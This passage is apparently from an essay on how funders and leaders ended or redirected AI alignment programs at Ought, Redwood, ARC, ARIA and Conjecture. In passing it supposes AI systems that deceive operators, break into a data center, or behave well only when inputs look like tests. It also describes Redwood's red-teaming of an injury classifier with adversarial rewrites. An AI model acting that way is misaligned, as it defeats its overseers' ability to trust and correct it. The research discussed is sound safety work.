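MIRI's leaders ended its unsuccessful programs before any funder did. Two other grant-funded nonprofits, Ought and Redwood Research, also changed direction without any public sign that a funder had refused to renew its support. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still pursuing its program, and it is too early to call it a success or a failure. The clearest case of a funder stopping work is that of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that cancelled parts of its Safeguarded AI program, mainly because AI had advanced faster than it expected.

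### Ought and factored cognition

Ought studied factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small parts that separate people or AI models can answer. This matters for alignment because AI systems may produce answers too long or complicated for anyone to check as a whole. If checking each small part is enough, people could still supervise such systems. Ought tested factored cognition with human participants and no machine learning.

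The difficult condition is that each person must work on one part of a question without seeing the rest. Someone who breaks down a question alone remembers all of it while working on each part, so their success doesn't show that strangers who each see one part could do the same. Ought (2018) reported in July of that year that it had run only informal experiments with single users. It thought it should already have tried basic experiments with several people, and it planned some with about five participants over the next two months. It still wanted to build a web app that could reuse stored answers before running extensive experiments.

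In January 2020 Ought published a detailed account of an experiment on judging arguments. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. The method works if every argument for a false claim contains a step that looks implausible by itself.

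Participants identified some invalid arguments this way, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle as it stood, even for arguments of one to five steps. Disagreement is a serious problem because errors accumulate. If, hypothetically, participants wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, a sound five-step argument passes every check only 59% of the time (0.9^5). If they wrongly reject 20%, it passes 33% of the time. More lenient participants would accept more sound arguments, but also more false ones.

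Ought listed possible improvements, such as larger trees of steps, evidence other than direct quotations, and different instructions for participants. But by November 2020 it was writing about forecasting tools, and it then moved on to Elicit, an AI research assistant that later became a company with investors. A reader of the January update eventually asked whether it was the last, since the results did not seem conclusive and Ought had talked about further experiments.

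Open Philanthropy does not appear to have prompted this change. After supporting Ought in November 2019, it recommended another $1,593,333 in 2020. The committee that averaged its members' proposals for MIRI also set this amount. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and gave no assessment of the experiments. Because the grant was general support, Ought could spend it on a new direction.

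If the turn to forecasting marks the end of the main spending, the program lasted about ten months after Ought's own negative finding. That would be short compared with Agent Foundations, but Ought had judged only the current version of its method and never announced that the program had failed. Some of the work also continued in its product, Elicit. Ought later described itself as a "product-driven research lab" and argued that building products and testing ideas was one of the best ways to affect AI safety. It released a primer on factored cognition and a tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer. When asked whether anyone still researched factored cognition apart from its use in Elicit, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, wasn't sure.

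Ought's original question, whether people could rely on an answer after checking only its parts, therefore remained largely open. A research assistant can be useful without settling that question, because users can value a tool that is usually right. Alignment needs a method that works even when the system producing the answer might be trying to mislead them.

### Redwood's attempt to eliminate one kind of failure

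Redwood's first large project was about rare failures. A powerful AI system might behave well on almost every input and still cause a disaster on one its developers never tried. Adversarial training is one possible remedy. Researchers search for inputs on which the model fails, train it on those inputs, and repeat.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for disaster. The system read three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. One language model proposed sentences. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence contained an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold.

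The researchers trained a classifier on 166,210 examples that contractors had labeled, and then attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier would accept as safe.
- GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

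They retrained the classifier after each type of attack. The final version was clearly harder to fool, but it did no better on ordinary text:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
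| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The thresholds were strict, at an estimated injury probability of about 0.2%, but they hardly reduced the quality of the stories. With the final classifier, raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement from the count of missed injuries, though it could have shown a large increase in failures. If the training had halved the true failure rate, the final classifier would have missed about one injury on average, but it would still have missed two or more about 26% of the time.

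Later in 2022 the team published a much harsher assessment. It had fallen well short of its goal of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. Failures still turned up in random samples. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. The team also said it regretted the tone of its original announcement, which had been misleading about how much it had achieved.

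The researchers had several explanations. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so most of the attacks were borderline cases. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could reuse the same simple tricks. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize the style of the attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The classifier was also small. Even at an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted passages, most of which people had labeled injurious.

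The task was also flawed because the classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. The disasters that most concern alignment researchers require a capable system acting deliberately, such as one that breaks into a data center and feeds its operators false information. A bigger classifier would probably have scored better on injuries without showing much about how to prevent such behavior.

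For these reasons, the team did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. It moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, so it would not have to wait for contractors. When a reader asked why it had stopped despite having so many ideas for improvement, the team replied that it could learn faster in simpler settings. The changes it had in mind would have meant starting almost from scratch anyway.

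Some outside critics thought that Redwood had made the problem too hard from the start by letting attackers write anything they liked, and that it should have studied earlier work more thoroughly. Redwood's Nate Thomas replied that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it began. He agreed that the team had made "important mistakes" but disagreed that it had misunderstood the state of the field.

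Failure was still easier to recognize in this project than in MIRI's programs. The project aimed to eliminate a specific kind of error, so one bad sentence was enough to show that it had not succeeded. The researchers did not need a reviewer with rare expertise to see this, and they published their verdict within months of the paper. MIRI and its reviewers, by contrast, had disagreed for years about whether a theorem was progress.

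### Causal scrubbing and Redwood's grants

Redwood's other early program tried to test explanations of how neural networks work. Its method, causal scrubbing, starts with a claim about which information matters inside the network, such as that one component only tracks whether the brackets in a text match. If that claim is true, replacing the component's internal values with its values from another text whose brackets also match should not change the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements the explanation allows and measures how much performance drops. A large drop means the explanation is missing something important.

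Thomas considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output up to that point, which suggests that Redwood's leaders did not think it had failed at the time. Redwood later turned mainly to AI control, which seeks to limit the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. That change doesn't show that its leaders thought causal scrubbing had failed, because organizations can leave a program for work they consider more urgent. Causal scrubbing therefore does not meet the definition of an unsuccessful program.

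Redwood had by then received a little over $21 million. About $20 million of that, or 94%, came from two Open Philanthropy grants, so Open Philanthropy could probably have ended most of Redwood's work by declining to renew its funding. Another $1.27 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances. Redwood spent roughly a third of its funding on running Constellation, a shared workspace.

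Redwood's researchers criticized their own project in public, which is some evidence against the worry that grantees will hide bad news from a funder they depend on. Like MIRI's leaders in 2020, they had funding that covered more than one project, which may have made the criticism easier.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisors in the 2016 review of MIRI, founded ARC to work on alignment methods that could scale to much more capable systems. Its theoretical program studies heuristic arguments, which are less strict than mathematical proofs but still derive an estimate from the structure of a computation. ARC wants to use them to estimate how likely a neural network is to do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test.

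ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

Estimating this by only trying random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. Real networks have much more complicated structure, which ARC doesn't expect people to understand directly. It wants an algorithm that can use an explanation even if the explanation is as large and incomprehensible as the network.

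In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is

variance of the outputs / N

According to the principle, some estimator can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time, given a good enough explanation of the network. ARC hopes that an estimator that only matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure.

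The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that a network behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't examined as on those it has. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and the only available argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because there is no reason yet to expect 1 from the other inputs. This rule is extremely cautious, but it could be useful with a system that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test.

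In 2025, ARC reported a method that competed with sampling for estimating the overlap of randomly chosen regions of space. It believed it also had a competitive method for simple neural networks with random weights, and it reported substantial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. ARC acknowledged that it previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress. The comparison with sampling gave it one, since a researcher can run both methods and see which has the smaller error.

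The new benchmark makes part of the program easier for a funder to review. Before 2025, a reviewer would mostly have had to judge the ideas, as Open Philanthropy's advisors did with Agent Foundations. Now even a reviewer who doubts the whole approach can check whether an algorithm beats sampling on a particular kind of network. But a method that succeeds on random networks may not work on trained ones, which have learned the behavior that ARC wants to explain.

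*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account from 2026, counts the algorithm for random networks among the program's best results. But it says ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to find learned structure and give it to an estimator, and that continued failure on this would be "a huge red flag". The program also needs to handle realistic inputs and specify what behavior developers should reward, but its researchers have spent very little time on either. ARC also hoped to detect when a model produces good-looking output for the wrong reasons, but the researcher could not explain how that would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could.

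Christiano (2026) announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was coming back as executive director to concentrate on this program. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He was fairly confident that explanations of neural networks exist, but gave less than even odds that finding them would be about as easy as training the networks. He thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a significant chance it would find out within 6 to 12 months.

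A 10% chance of success can justify continuing if success would be valuable enough. Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller benefits, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks existing alignment and control methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants another approach to be ready. Both estimates favor ARC, which he leads.

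Funders can use his timetable to decide when to ask for results. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a member of ARC said that it could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small ones, would be a huge milestone. ARC is also prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training. If ARC still can't explain such small networks by late 2027, funders will have good reason, based on its own statements, to doubt the program.

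The program's outcome is still unresolved. An earlier critic reviewed the common objections to ARC's overall plan and found ARC's usual answers unconvincing. An ARC researcher replied that the strongest argument for the work did not depend on the full plan, because a theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something. That may be true, but it would also make the program harder to stop, since ARC could fall far short of its plan and still claim a worthwhile result.

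ARC's known grants were small compared with Redwood's. Open Philanthropy first gave it $265,000 for general support in March 2022. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) records another $1.25 million over two years, awarded that November. In July 2025, after the second grant should have run out, Open Philanthropy still listed only those two. ARC considered its progress then the fastest in years, so it presumably had other money. It isn't clear whether ARC had asked for a renewal.

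### When the FTX money disappeared

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after taking billions of dollars from its customers. Its Future Fund had become an important source of AI safety grants that year. The collapse is useful for comparing programs because the funding disappeared for reasons unrelated to their research.

ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation and had not spent most of it. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside, and by 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC found this decision easy because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant was for the same amount, which suggests it may have replaced the FTX money, though Open Philanthropy described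 its purpose only as general support.

Redwood never received the $6.6 million it had been awaiting from the Future Fund. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and it continued to operate. Neither organization appears to have closed an alignment program because of the collapse.

Smaller recipients could be more exposed. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* is a first-person account by someone who received two grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022, for work outside alignment research, and had spent 80% of the money by November. ARC acknowledged that the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had worse prospects of raising more. Some alignment projects probably ended at this point or never started, but individuals who give up after losing a grant have little reason to write about it publicly, and the organizations with a clear public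 record are mostly those that survived.

Survival depended more on having another funder than on having good results. ARC had no benchmark for its research in 2022, and Redwood had just published a critical assessment of its own main project. A program with better results but no funder except FTX would have been in more danger than ARC or Redwood. A funding shock of this kind therefore cannot replace a renewal review, though both make organizations ask for money again.

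### ARIA cancels two stages of its own program

ARIA had more direct control over Safeguarded AI than Open Philanthropy had over the research it funded. ARIA appoints program directors, who choose a goal, divide the work among outside teams and decide what to fund at each stage. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million. Its director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), wanted to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems would do in settings such as energy grids.

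In the original plan, people would describe a system and its safety requirements mathematically, an AI would propose how to run it, and a gatekeeper would allow only proposals with a suitable guarantee. The first part of the work would build the mathematical tools, the second would develop AI that could use them, and the third would apply them to computer-controlled physical systems.

In late 2025, ARIA was about to choose a team for the main phase of the second part. Davidad had come to believe that ordinary commercial AI would soon have many of the abilities this team was supposed to develop. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, matched his impression. He told colleagues he would more likely than not select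 nobody.

ARIA's chief technology officer asked why ARIA should not stop the selection immediately. Stopping had not occurred to davidad, because applications were about to close, but he quickly agreed. The chief executive approved the decision in a single call, and ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of the third part and directed its applications toward cybersecurity. Davidad had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. His plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this false. It also thought countries were now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper system in time. Teams already working on the first phase could finish as scheduled, and ARIA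 considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA stopped the planned second part before the team that would have done most of the work existed, so the research had not failed. ARIA expected others to produce the same abilities anyway, which reduced the value of funding them. It said its conviction in the overall vision was unchanged. The case therefore isn't a clear example of a review detecting a weak program.

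Funding the program in stages made the decision easier. ARIA had not yet committed to a team for the main phase, so nobody lost an existing grant. If it had paid for the whole program at the start, it would have had to break contracts or fund work that its own director considered unnecessary. But davidad would still have gone through the selection if a colleague hadn't questioned it. When a funding decision is scheduled, people may focus on whom to fund and forget that they can choose nobody.

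The director also had little to lose by stopping, because ARIA kept the £18 million within his program and let him spend it on the part he now considered more valuable. Like him, MIRI's leaders were the people best placed to judge their work, and they could keep their funding when they gave up their 2017 research directions.

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that fixed terms also help. The agency's directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and ARIA says this forces them to cut projects that aren't working. Davidad handed the program to Nora Ammann in 2026 after almost three years and remained as a technical advisor. His published reasons for the cancellation concern AI progress, not his term, so the case gives this argument only limited support. The handover meant that someone other than the program's original designer would direct its next phase,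 although Ammann had helped shape the program from the beginning.

### The best evidence for patience

The best evidence against reviewing programs more often and more strictly comes from biomedical research, although the cases so far might suggest that funders should do so. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

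HHMI appointed scientists for five years and let them change projects freely. Its first review was fairly lenient, and if it decided not to renew an appointment, it phased out support over two years. NIH, by contrast, usually funded a specific project for three to five years, expected the results the scientist had proposed, and was less forgiving of early failure.

HHMI chose outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would have confused the effect of its money with the quality of the people it selected. The economists therefore compared changes in the HHMI scientists' output over time with those of a control group who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. They estimated that HHMI's support led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations.

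The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Since their total output rose by 39%, the share of such papers barely changed, while the share of exceptional papers rose by about 40% (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41). More tolerance for failure apparently helped because it encouraged scientists to explore unfamiliar subjects, where a few projects did extremely well.

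The evidence from HHMI supports funding capable alignment researchers for several years and letting them change direction, but not funding a particular program indefinitely. HHMI still reviewed its scientists, and they could drop a disappointing project without losing their appointment. Its terms were closer to the general support that Ought and Redwood received than to a long grant for one method.

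The result may also apply imperfectly to alignment research. Azoulay and his colleagues could count citations, a rough but widely accepted sign of influence in biology, but an alignment paper can attract many citations without making a future AI system safer. The HHMI scientists had strong records in an established field, while the founders of an alignment program may be working on a problem that nobody has solved even in a simple form. HHMI could also wait decades for a breakthrough, whereas researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years have less use for a method that might take that long to produce results.

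Besides longer funding, HHMI offered more freedom, useful feedback and considerable prestige, so the economists could not say how much of the benefit came from the longer funding alone. A funder that copied only the five-year term might get a much smaller benefit. It might also fund a weak program for five years if the researchers felt bound to the project they had proposed.

### One dominant funder

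Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has become a much larger funder since it reviewed MIRI in 2016. The following rough estimates, which someone compiled in 2026 from public information, cover AI safety as a whole and not only alignment research:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
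| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |

Coefficient's share among these five would fall from about 76% to 58%. The figures may count some money twice, since funders sometimes give through one another. Several smaller funders also accept applications, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

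A dominant funder such as Coefficient may be able to end an expensive program by refusing to fund it, but only shrink a cheap one. Redwood could hardly have replaced $20 million with grants from the smaller funders. ARC was apparently able to continue its theoretical work after its last listed grant ran out, because a few researchers cost much less than Redwood's whole operation. Some members of MIRI's former Agent Foundations team tried to continue on even less.

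A refusal can also influence other funders, who may assume that Coefficient investigated the program and found a problem. Coefficient might instead have preferred something else or never looked closely. It usually finds its grants through its own research rather than open applications, so it may never have considered a program that it doesn't fund. In 2019, Open Philanthropy noticed that donors sometimes overestimated how thoroughly it had investigated the organizations it supported.

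Suppose there are ten independent funders, each with enough money to support an unusual but sound program, and each with a 20% chance of seeing its value. The chance that at least one will fund it is

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

With only one such funder, the chance is 20%. But having ten funders also helps weak programs. If each has a 5% chance of mistakenly supporting one, it will find money 40% of the time, compared with 5% when there is a single funder. (The percentages are invented, and real funders talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent.)

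When funding is concentrated, weak programs are easier to stop, but unusual ones are also less likely to survive a mistaken refusal. New funders reduce that risk only if they judge programs for themselves. If Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation hire advisors with the same views as Coefficient's, a researcher whom Coefficient has declined won't be much more likely to get funded, even with more places to apply.

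## 2022 to 2026: alignment research paid for by venture capital

A research team that grantmakers turn down can try investors instead. Conjecture, a London company founded to do alignment research, raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors. It gave up its first research program within a year, and in March 2026 its chief executive announced that the whole project was ending. By contrast, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised about $3 billion from investors while promising to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system.

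### What an investor counts as a result

Under staged financing, each round's money should last until the company has made enough progress to persuade investors to pay more per share in the next round. A first round might pay for a prototype, a second for finding customers and a third for expansion. If the company has nothing to show, it has to sell its shares more cheaply or can't sell them at all. Investors who have lost interest can wait for the cash to run out instead of closing the company themselves.

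Most young companies lose their investors' money, so the few that succeed have to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund wants to triple its money on average, and a company has a 10% chance of paying out. If it does pay out, the fund needs

3 / 0.10 = 30

times its investment. A $10 million stake must become worth $300 million. If that stake is a third of the company, the company must become worth $900 million. The required return depends on what the investor wants as well as on the company:

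| Investor | Average return wanted | Chance of a payout | Value a $10 million stake must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 3 times | 10% | $300 million |
| Fund, after the company wins its first large customers | 3 times | 15% | $200 million |
| Wealthy individual who only wants to break even | 1 time | 10% | $100 million |

An alignment result affects this calculation only if it changes the chance or size of a payout. Suppose a team publishes a method for telling when a model is lying, which every AI developer can then use for free. The discovery may benefit the world greatly, but if nobody pays the company for it, the investor's stake is worth no more than before. If the team also sold software that checked customers' models for lies, the discovery would count toward the stake's value. A careful negative result might save other researchers a year of wasted work, but it is even less likely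 to find a buyer.

### Conjecture's first program

Conjecture announced its launch in April 2022. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, and Leahy became chief executive. Much of the early team came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had built some of the first large open-source language models. The investors included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. The founders chose a for-profit company because they thought it would let them raise money quickly while leaving them free to expand their alignment research.

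LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists three parts of the first program: new ways of reasoning about large language models, interpretability methods that would work at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment. The best-known product of the first part was an essay on "simulators", which proposed that a language model is best understood as something that can simulate many different characters, depending on the text it has to continue. On this view, asking what the model itself wants may be the wrong question, because each character may want something different.

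The interpretability team tried several ways of dividing a neural network into parts that a person could understand. One treated the network as a patchwork of regions, each with simple, linear behavior. Another broke up the network's tables of weights mathematically and checked whether the pieces corresponded to recognizable topics. A third used sparse autoencoders to address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and legal contracts. A sparse autoencoder learns many more features than there are neurons, with only a few active at any time, and uses them to represent the network's activity. Ideally, cats and contracts then appear as separate features.

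Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator meant to help new researchers develop their own alignment agendas. Adam Shimi, who led it, later published a retrospective in which he apparently judged that it had not achieved its goals, and he moved on to other projects.

In November 2022, after eight months, Conjecture's leaders published a retrospective. They thought they had put too much effort into the simulators essay, partly because experienced researchers had not found its framing helpful. They also thought they had spent too long polishing their work and making it easy to follow. Someone who later defended the company said its researchers had been unhappy with the speed and quality of the early work and had switched to sprints of about two weeks, in which they tried a new idea, wrote up what they had found, and dropped the idea if it looked unpromising.

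The retrospective contains the first recorded doubt about the program, and by then Conjecture was already turning to something else. This is the shortest persistence of any case so far. Leahy, Black and Alfour had little reason to defend a program they had begun only months earlier, and they preferred a new idea. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, lead author of the post on sparse autoencoders.

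That post was influential. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher counts helping to start the "SAE boom" among his achievements of the decade (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). He is assessing his own work, but large AI companies did take up the method, with mixed results. Conjecture's investors got nothing from this because the company had published the idea, the people who understood it best had left, and much richer companies developed it further.

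### Cognitive emulation

The new program was cognitive emulation, or CoEm, which Leahy and Alfour introduced in early 2023 in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. They wanted to build AI systems that reason the way people do, so that people could understand the systems and predict their limits. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* illustrates the aim with a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

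A conventional chess program may examine millions of positions before it moves. If a player asks why it gave up a bishop, the only explanation may be that the move scored highest. A CoEm would instead work through steps a strong human player might take. It would identify that the enemy king is exposed, list two or three ways to attack it, and check the most promising one a few moves ahead. A person could inspect each step and object to a bad one.

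The safety argument is that if each step does only what a person could do, and the system can act only by combining such steps, its designers have some basis for saying what it can't do. They could then use it for difficult work without first solving the harder problem of giving an unbounded system the right goals. Leahy and Alfour saw CoEm as an intermediate stage that might make a full solution easier to find. Like Ought's factored cognition, it depends on small steps that people can check, but Conjecture wanted to build the resemblance to human thought into the system itself.

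However, a language model can write out human-looking reasoning while computing its answer in some other way. To rule this out, Conjecture would have needed either components it understood or good tools for looking inside them, and it had just moved away from developing such tools. Leahy had also come to doubt interpretability. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that it faced barriers to making very capable AI safer and that by default it would probably be dangerous on balance.

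Readers of the proposal asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it. Conjecture withheld the details of its plan and had a strict policy on information that might be dangerous if it spread. Under this policy, only Leahy had access to every private project. MIRI had kept most of its research private after 2018, which made it similarly hard to evaluate.

One commenter sharply lowered their expectations of Conjecture after reading the CoEm proposal. They argued that other groups could use interpretability tools and ideas such as simulators even if Conjecture failed, but that CoEm would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another commenter thought this counted in CoEm's favor, because other researchers tend to neglect projects that will either achieve very little or succeed spectacularly.

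Venture investors usually like bets of the second kind. CoEm was also easier to imagine as a product than the earlier research, since a bank or hospital might well pay for an AI system whose reasoning it could audit. The new program therefore suited Conjecture's investors better, but this does not show that they caused the change. Conjecture's leaders had criticized the earlier work on its merits, and Leahy's doubts about interpretability had nothing to do with sales.

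### The 2023 critique

In June 2023 a small anonymous group published a long critique of Conjecture as part of a series on large AI safety organizations. They called most of its public research low quality and thought that all of it together would not have met even the standard for a workshop paper. They complained of unstated assumptions, selective evidence, and isolated observations that nobody followed up. They found some merit in the simulators essay but thought most specialists already had similar ideas. They considered Redwood's causal scrubbing more original and more rigorous.

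The critics also thought Conjecture had grown too fast. It grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22, most of whom joined in 2022. The usual advice to startup founders is to keep the team small until they have a product people want. The critics argued that a research team should likewise find a promising direction before it hires. A large staff makes it harder to change course, because managers spend more time on coordination and people defend their existing projects. Alignment researchers also get weaker feedback than startups, whose customers quickly show whether they want the product.

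The critics' other main worry was Conjecture's investors. About a third of the staff were developing products, and the first, a transcription service called Verbalize, seemed no better to the critics than free alternatives. If Conjecture found a good product, a competitor could copy it using a more powerful model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to buy access to such models or train its own, and either would add to the race it had set out to make safer. The critics also pointed out that Friedman strongly favored open-source AI, which fitted badly with Conjecture's secrecy.

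They reported, citing sources they would not name, that Conjecture had presented itself as much more focused on products to investors than to safety funders. They recommended that it get no further funding until it had stronger research and better governance, for example by having its voting shares pass to an independent board once the company exceeded a certain value.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece. They agreed that their research output had been weak and noted that they had already said so publicly. But they thought the critics had judged an outdated strategy and ignored the current one. They believed much of the critique's material came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who advised it on grants. They considered those discussions a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organization had undergone. They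 also suspected that the attack on their reputation was motivated by a strategic disagreement, because they had criticized the movement's funders for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic.

The critics replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone and removed two passages drawn from private material, but kept their conclusions. They could have said little about Conjecture's current strategy, since the company had published so little about it.

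Because the critique was anonymous, readers could check its comments on published research but not its claims about private conversations. A commenter who had talked to current and former staff had heard that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction, and that every investor knew what they were paying for. The commenter thought the investors' aims matched Conjecture's fairly well for venture capital. Individuals who invest their own money often care about more than the return, as in the last row of the table above. The critique and the commenter could both be partly right if different investors heard different pitches, which the critics thought possible.

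### How long to wait for a hit

The same commenter also objected more generally to judging groups like Conjecture by their early output. Conjecture was deliberately trying many ideas in the hope that one would be very good, and a research group of this kind will have little to show for most of its life. The commenter thought outsiders should judge its process instead, because otherwise researchers would learn to choose small, safe projects.

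A made-up example shows when this defense works. Suppose a sound process gives each two-week sprint a 2% chance of a major discovery, and an unsound process gives it no chance. One team completes 17 sprints in eight months. Even with a sound process, the probability that it finds nothing is

0.98^17 = 0.71

As the commenter maintained, finding nothing in eight months is weak evidence against the process. A funder who starts out 50% confident in it should drop only to 41%.

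Four teams working this way complete 68 sprints in the same time. The probability that every sprint finds nothing falls to 25%, and the funder's confidence should fall from 50% to 20%. A larger organization tries more ideas, so a funder can learn more from its failures. This supports the critics, who thought $10 million and a team of about 20 were a lot to provide on speculation alone. The commenter had cited ARC as a group worth believing in before it had results, but the critics noted that its theory team seemed to have only three people.

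Another commenter asked why the funder should start at 50%. Anyone can claim to be pursuing rare, large successes, so a funder needs a reason to expect them from a particular team. For ARC that reason was Christiano's earlier research, and the critics knew of nothing comparable by Conjecture's leaders.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a discovery. The defender had met independent researchers who changed direction because of Conjecture's work on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders. The defender also pointed out that about three people had produced it in two weeks. The critics answered that the time spent on all the sprints that led nowhere should be counted too. They were right, but they had also said that Conjecture's preliminary findings generally did not change their views. Other researchers later used the method widely, so the critics probably underrated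 at least one finding. An investor could not have learned from the exchange what Conjecture could sell.

### Money runs short, and the company closes

Conjecture had tried to raise a larger round from investors sympathetic to AI safety so that it could grow as an alignment research organization. According to the critics, this round largely failed, so Conjecture turned more toward ordinary venture investors. Some safety funders supported it, but with much less than it had asked for. The collapse of FTX, in the same month as Conjecture's retrospective, removed one of the company's backers and a possible source of grants.

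In 2023 Conjecture grew more slowly than it had planned, apparently because it couldn't raise enough money. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per employee, a staff of 22 would have spent $10 million in about two years and three months. Conjecture lasted almost four years from its launch, so it must have found other income or cut its costs.

Conjecture's founders held most of the voting shares and venture investors owned about a third of the company, so the investors could not have closed a research program against the founders' wishes. They could only decline to buy more shares. Ordinary investors and safety funders together seem to have limited Conjecture's size, much as Open Philanthropy influenced the size of MIRI's 2017 program more than how long it lasted.

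Leahy announced the end of the project in a March 2026 retrospective. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. He had already signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and had written with Alfour about why people who said they favored a pause did so little to bring one about. In 2024 the two co-wrote *The Compendium* with others, which argued at length that AI companies were heading for catastrophe. By late 2026 Leahy was commenting in the press on AI systems that had disobeyed instructions. MIRI's leaders had also turned from technical research to persuading governments, but their organization had the reserves to make that change itself.

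If cognitive emulation (CoEm) lasted until the company closed, it persisted for about two years and nine months after the critics expressed doubts in June 2023. That is much shorter than for Agent Foundations and longer than for MIRI's 2017 research directions. But the critics were anonymous, and a company can close without anyone having shown that its main idea was wrong, so the closure alone doesn't make CoEm an unsuccessful program in the sense used for the other cases.

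### When only the name survives

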